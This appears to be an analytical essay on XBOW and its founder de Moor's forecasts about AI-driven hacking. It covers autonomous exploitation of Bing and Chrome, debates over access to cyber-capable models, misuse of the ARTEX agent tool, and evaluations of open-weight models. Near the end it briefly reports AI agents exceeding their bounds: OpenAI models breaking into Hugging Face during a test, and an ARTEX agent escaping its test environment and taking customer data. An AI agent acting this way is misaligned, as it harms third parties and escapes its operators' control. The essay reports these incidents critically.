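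XBOW gave no time or cost for the Bing find. It wrote that there was "no human in the loop", though de Moor has said that someone has to choose the target. The validator also almost recorded successful attacks as failures, because it checked for Linux output and some of Bing's servers ran Windows. XBOW wrote that "the investigation" widened the check, but did not say whether an agent or an engineer did this.

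The flaw was a command injection, a type on Koran's list, and it gave control of machines at one of the world's largest software companies. XBOW acknowledges that the type is old and credits the find to persistence. De Moor now uses the find in talks as evidence that autonomous systems can compete with elite hackers, according to XBOW's *Inside the Rise of Autonomous AI Hackers*. The find is a better response to Koran than to Ellis, because a program can easily confirm that a server has run a command.

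The Chrome attack, which de Moor announced on XBOW's blog in October, was technically harder. Chrome runs the code in web pages inside two nested sandboxes, barriers meant to keep a malicious page away from the rest of the computer. XBOW's attack crossed both, so just loading a page could let an attacker run programs on a Windows machine. Google confirmed and fixed all three flaws and paid its top reward of $250,000, as The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) reported. XBOW says nobody used the flaws against Chrome's users.

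Dolan-Gavitt (2026) writes in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that XBOW built the attack between 2 and 7 August 2026, with about $40,000 in charges for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He estimates that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months. But XBOW had set itself the challenge in January, and its first complete Chrome attack took two months. The six days and the $40,000 exclude that earlier work, and the $40,000 also excludes salaries. The August run still earned far more than its computing cost, unlike the bounty hunting of 2025.

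People did much more here than on HackerOne. The agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and wrote first drafts of the exploits. XBOW's researchers divided up the work, chose the targets, challenged the agents' results, redirected their searches and decided which pieces to combine. They also had backups ready, which saved one version of the attack when one of the flaws it used turned out to be already known to Google.

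In a press release carried by Taiwan's Central News Agency, 中央社, as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), de Moor said that one researcher with six days and about $40,000 of computing could now build what used to take months. That researcher was Dolan-Gavitt, an expert who could draw on the company's months of practice, so an ordinary hacker could not expect the same result for the same money. The press release also credits XBOW's platform, but Dolan-Gavitt worked out the cost from the logs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it is unclear how much XBOW's commercial product contributed.

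XBOW's reward was Google's first for such an attack under the rules introduced in April 2026, but Google had already paid the same sum in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025*. XBOW also wasn't the only team using AI for this kind of work. In Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I*, another group of researchers describes building a chain of five Chrome vulnerabilities with Gemini, Claude and other tools. The group finished in early June 2026, after three months of part-time work.

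## Does de Moor think AI favours attackers or defenders, and has he been right?

De Moor thinks AI helps attackers more at first, and that defenders can gain the advantage later if they adopt it. XBOW built the Chrome attack so that Google could fix the flaws, but it used a publicly available OpenAI model, and criminals can use such models too.

### More code, more attacks

His argument starts with the people who write software. He told Sequoia Capital in 2024 that AI lets everybody create code, though few of them know about security. The models learned from public code that contains many old vulnerabilities, so they produce more code with more flaws. Waisman similarly told SiliconANGLE (2026), in an interview that XBOW sponsored, that "everyone from sales to marketing" now writes code with AI tools.

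De Moor gave no figures for this step, which depends on the rate of flaws as well as the amount of code. If AI doubled the code a company wrote but halved the flaws per line, the total number of flaws would stay the same.

Attackers use AI too. A shortage of experts used to hold criminals back, because a sophisticated attack had to earn enough to justify a skilled person's time. De Moor thinks criminals now mainly need computing power, which keeps getting cheaper. A small pharmacy's website that may not be worth a week of an expert's time could be worth attacking for a few dollars of computing.

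He concludes that defenders must find the exploitable flaws first, by testing continuously and before release. According to XBOW's summary of an interview with him, he expects this to favour defenders eventually, because they can test a system before anyone else can reach it. If the pharmacy tests its new search box overnight and fixes the flaw before releasing it in the morning, attackers never see the flaw. The pharmacy also has the source code and can let an agent attack a private copy a hundred times. Defenders don't have that head start with software that is already online, which is one reason to expect trouble before they gain the advantage.

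The security experts Adkins, Evron and Schneier also warned, in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), that AI agents could shift the balance completely towards attackers unless new kinds of AI-assisted defence arise. But their evidence included XBOW's HackerOne ranking, so their view is not entirely independent of de Moor's results.

### The chaos phase

In *The Chaos Phase*, an XBOW post from the second half of 2025 that the company lists under his name, de Moor forecast that attackers using AI would outpace most defenders over the next 24 months and cause an "unprecedented spike" in successful intrusions. He calls this period the "chaos phase". He expected defenders who automated to then catch up and get ahead. The 24 months end in the second half of 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast.

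His evidence only weakly supported his forecast. He cited a 4,151 percent rise in phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up passwords) and a rise in deepfakes. These attacks deceive people, and testing a website does not stop them. He also cited the 136 million patient records breached in 2023, before the autonomous agents he was warning about appeared. His claim that XBOW works 80 times faster than manual teams probably comes from dividing the human testers' 40-hour limit in the 2024 test by XBOW's 28 minutes.

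De Moor (2026), in *Security in 2026*, was more specific about what would fail. He argued that yearly or quarterly tests go out of date at once when attackers probe continuously, that alarms come too late if an attack finishes in minutes, and that people cannot check every finding by hand when hundreds arrive overnight. His main example was GTG-1002, an intrusion in which an AI agent carried out several stages of the attack. One intrusion showed that such attacks were possible, but not that they were common, though better evidence came later in the year.

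### Who should have the tools?

De Moor told Sequoia Capital that building XBOW was "an imperative for the free world", because otherwise "the bad guys will get there first". This reasoning works only if attackers would get such tools anyway.

He also thinks AI labs should maximise their models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic built a model that was very good at hacking, Mythos Preview, but restricted access to selected partners, vendors and researchers. He and Anthropic therefore disagree mostly about who should be allowed to use such a model.

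In *GPT-5.5: Democratizing Cyber Capabilities*, Waisman and de Moor (2026) compare Anthropic's restricted access to Mythos Preview with vendor-sec, an invitation-only mailing list from around 2000. Software makers and a few trusted researchers secretly shared vulnerabilities there while they prepared fixes. The vulnerabilities leaked, they write, so insiders knew about them and everyone else did not. They expect other labs to reproduce Mythos Preview's capabilities, but until then a regional hospital without access has to manage without them. They propose broad access for registered users, with guardrails and records that make abuse traceable. They compare this to gun licensing and praise OpenAI for releasing GPT-5.5 in roughly this way.

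The comparison with vendor-sec is loose. Any member of the list could leak a vulnerability in one email, while Anthropic keeps its model on servers it controls and can cut a user off. Their argument that other labs will catch up is stronger, but even a short head start is useful. In a joint interview with de Moor, Apoorv Agrawal of the investment firm Altimeter Capital argued that a few weeks' advantage can greatly reduce defenders' exposure to new vulnerabilities, according to XBOW's *Cyber Defenders and Attackers Turn to AI*.

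OpenAI's approach also turned out to be less open than the post suggested. Waisman and de Moor described GPT-5.5 as open to everyone in ChatGPT, but also wrote that every user was a registered company. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber* (2026) that it was releasing a more specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only in limited preview. By August both companies were restricting their strongest hacking capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*.

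People still disagree about how many organisations should have access to the most capable models. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* says a few hundred have access to the most capable American ones, and objects to so few having it because nobody can know who will be attacked next. This supports de Moor's complaint, but he also has a stake in the answer, since XBOW had early access to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 and planned to sell tests that run on GPT-5.5.

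### The cloud-only rule and ARTEX

De Moor's safeguard for his own product is to run it only in XBOW's cloud, where the company can check who owns each target.

ARTEX shows what can happen without such a rule. It is a pentesting tool in which AI agents plan and carry out an attack after a person sets the goal. A user called Autumn-27 published its code on GitHub on 26 July 2026 for authorised testing, and attackers were using it within weeks (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months*). In October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that someone had used it to breach a South Korean finance company. Autumn-27 denied any involvement and closed the project, but GitHub users had already copied it more than 12,000 times.

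Several groups of attackers have used the tool on a large scale. CrowdStrike says a group linked to China used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a person steering the agents at key points. Microsoft describes attackers who used it to search GitHub for leaked passwords and keys, then broke into accounts with them. In one case, an agent went from searching to stealing data in five minutes.

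The episode supports de Moor's choice, because XBOW can cut off a customer, while Autumn-27 could not recall the copies. But the rule protects people only from misuse of XBOW. Criminals who cannot get XBOW can use ARTEX, and XBOW's blog posts explain much of its design to anyone who wants to build something similar. ARTEX also supports his claim that attackers would get such tools anyway, though they got this one from someone who built it for defenders.

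### Six to nine months

In a talk on 20 April 2026, de Moor said defenders had six to nine months before open-weight models caught up, which means between about 20 October 2026 and 20 January 2027. The natural model to compare them with is Mythos Preview, the strongest hacking model known at the time. Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so neither registration nor a cloud-only rule can control its use.

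The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own estimate of the gap in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the network attacks, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

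Adding four to seven months to Mythos Preview's April debut gives August to November 2026, somewhat earlier than de Moor's window. But AISI warned against extrapolating this way. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large jumps, and the earlier lag does not predict when open models will match them.

The next strong candidate was Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on 16 July and promised to make open-weight. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. In April, Mythos Preview had been the first model to finish it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts and completed 17 steps on average. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5.

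Kimi K3 was further behind at building exploits. In 41 tests on the part of Chrome that runs websites' code, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the best models did so in about 20. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that Kimi K3 solved none of the problems in the firm's hardest set.

Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks of safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The security firm Semgrep (2026) found in its own test that the model matched Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities and cost much less. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 scored as well on Epoch AI's broader index of hacking ability as closed models had six to seven months earlier. Counting back from the August launch, that means the closed models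 of January or February, before Mythos Preview.

None of these tests shows an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview. As of early December 2026, the earlier end of de Moor's range has passed without a clear match, and the later end is six weeks away. In July, XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* predicted that open-weight models would reach the level of Mythos in about half a year, around January 2027, which is consistent with the later date.

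Even a match in January would leave open models behind the newest closed ones. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's two Astra models, with their safeguards switched off, solved an AISI network in every completed run. That network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind XBOW's Chrome attack, failed to solve it every time.

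### Attackers did not need the best model

De Moor's deadline matters less if weaker models are already good enough for attackers. XBOW argued in July that an attacker only has to find one working exploit before the cost becomes too high, while a defender has to worry about every flaw. A cheap model that often fails can therefore still suit an attacker.

The price differences are large. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 a task for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attempt on a website costs the same amounts, and that the expensive model breaks into 10 percent of sites and the cheap one into 2 percent. The average cost of a break-in is then

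$12.50 / 0.10 = $125 for the expensive model, and $0.28 / 0.02 = $14 for the cheap one.

A criminal who doesn't care which site they break into would choose the cheap model, while the owner of a single site would prefer the one that finds more flaws. But cheap attempts don't help with a task the model can't do, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did poorly on the simulated network.

Ziegler told CyberScoop in *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that cheaper models tended to get lost on long tasks until early 2026, but by August he thought they had become useful enough "purely from an attacker's perspective". In *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), a consultant at the security firm GuidePoint told Axios that criminal hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around GLM-5.2's safeguards.

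AI-assisted attacks rose soon afterwards. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. Google also saw attackers use teams of AI agents in real intrusions, according to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026).

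De Moor was right that attacks would increase and that open models would contribute. But the increase began before his six months had passed, with open models that had not yet caught up. If defenders took his deadline as the time they had before the danger arrived, they had less time than they thought. The resold access also weakens his case for broad registration, because registering users does not help much if they pass their access on.

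### Stolen passwords and unfixed flaws

Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, argues that stolen passwords, phishing, known but unfixed flaws, and networks that let an intruder move around freely are a bigger problem for most organisations than new vulnerabilities. Criminals who can buy a password don't need a new exploit. The attackers who used ARTEX to look for leaked passwords fit this pattern, since AI made an old method faster. The National Cyber Security Centre likewise found the autumn attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

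Elze does expect the new models to shorten the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first working exploit, which makes slow repairs more dangerous. De Moor warns that attackers increasingly exploit flaws before anyone has announced them, according to XBOW's summary of one of his talks. An owner cannot install a fix that does not exist yet, so for those flaws de Moor's advice to search for them first is sound. For flaws already announced, the pharmacy might gain more from installing the fixes it already has.

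De Moor and Elze also differ on how the attackers' advantage will end. De Moor expects defenders to win by testing faster. Elze points out that earlier waves of attack faded when the technology changed. For example, thieves stole card numbers from shops' tills until chip cards and better encryption made the stolen data much less useful. De Moor comes close to Elze's view when he writes that attacks should "fail by default", but his product finds flaws one at a time, while the changes Elze describes removed whole types of attack.

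A further difficulty is that AI finds flaws faster than people fix them. In one Anthropic experiment that CyberScoop described, AI agents working separately found 21 vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects, and a coordinated team found 266. In Anthropic's public ledger of flaws its models have found, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent had been fixed, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). That share should rise because some of the reports are recent, but many open-source maintainers are volunteers with limited time to fix flaws.

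De Moor replies that defenders should fix proven exploits before the theoretical problems on a scanner's list. Elze's own reasoning supports him, because Elze thinks the flaws that matter are the few that attackers can reach and use at an acceptable cost. But proof is an incomplete guide, because companies decided that many of XBOW's HackerOne reports needed no fix, and next year's models may easily exploit a flaw that today's cannot.

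XBOW's customers are also better placed than the maintainers in Anthropic's ledger, because they test their own software and employ programmers who can fix it before release. XBOW plans to build agents that repair the vulnerabilities they find, which would address the bottleneck directly.

AI has arguably helped defenders more than attackers so far. The companies with the strongest models have restricted access to them, and Microsoft and Google fixed the Bing and Chrome flaws with no known attacks. The autumn attacks mostly repeated old methods. But finding a flaw protects no one until someone fixes it, so the ledger's thousands of open reports are only a potential benefit.

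De Moor also profits when people believe his warnings. In the chaos phase post, he recommends the kind of product he sells, and XBOW has used "The Chaos Phase" as the title of a promotional event. This is a good reason to distrust his precise numbers, such as the 24 months, but a weaker reason to distrust the general trend he describes. AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and Microsoft have also reported fast-improving models or attackers who use them, and none of these organisations depends on selling XBOW.

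### AI beyond security

De Moor has said little in public about the risks of AI outside security, and his few remarks on its wider effects are hopeful. He told Sequoia Capital that he expected the biggest long-term benefits in health and biology, and that AI could reduce the harm social media does to children's mental health. He praised "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay on AI's potential benefits by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He was also optimistic about personalised education, according to XBOW's *Hackers with GPUs Offensive Security in the AI Era*, a summary of a conference conversation with him that gets his name wrong in places.

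De Moor's public case is mostly about people who use AI to attack other people. But two attacks by AI systems in 2026 were unintended. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during an internal test. In the autumn, a researcher's ARTEX agent escaped its test environment and took customer data from the software company WorkOS. De Moor saw a mild version of this problem in his "overeager" early system, and XBOW built guardrails against it, but he has treated it as a matter of making a product safe to sell.
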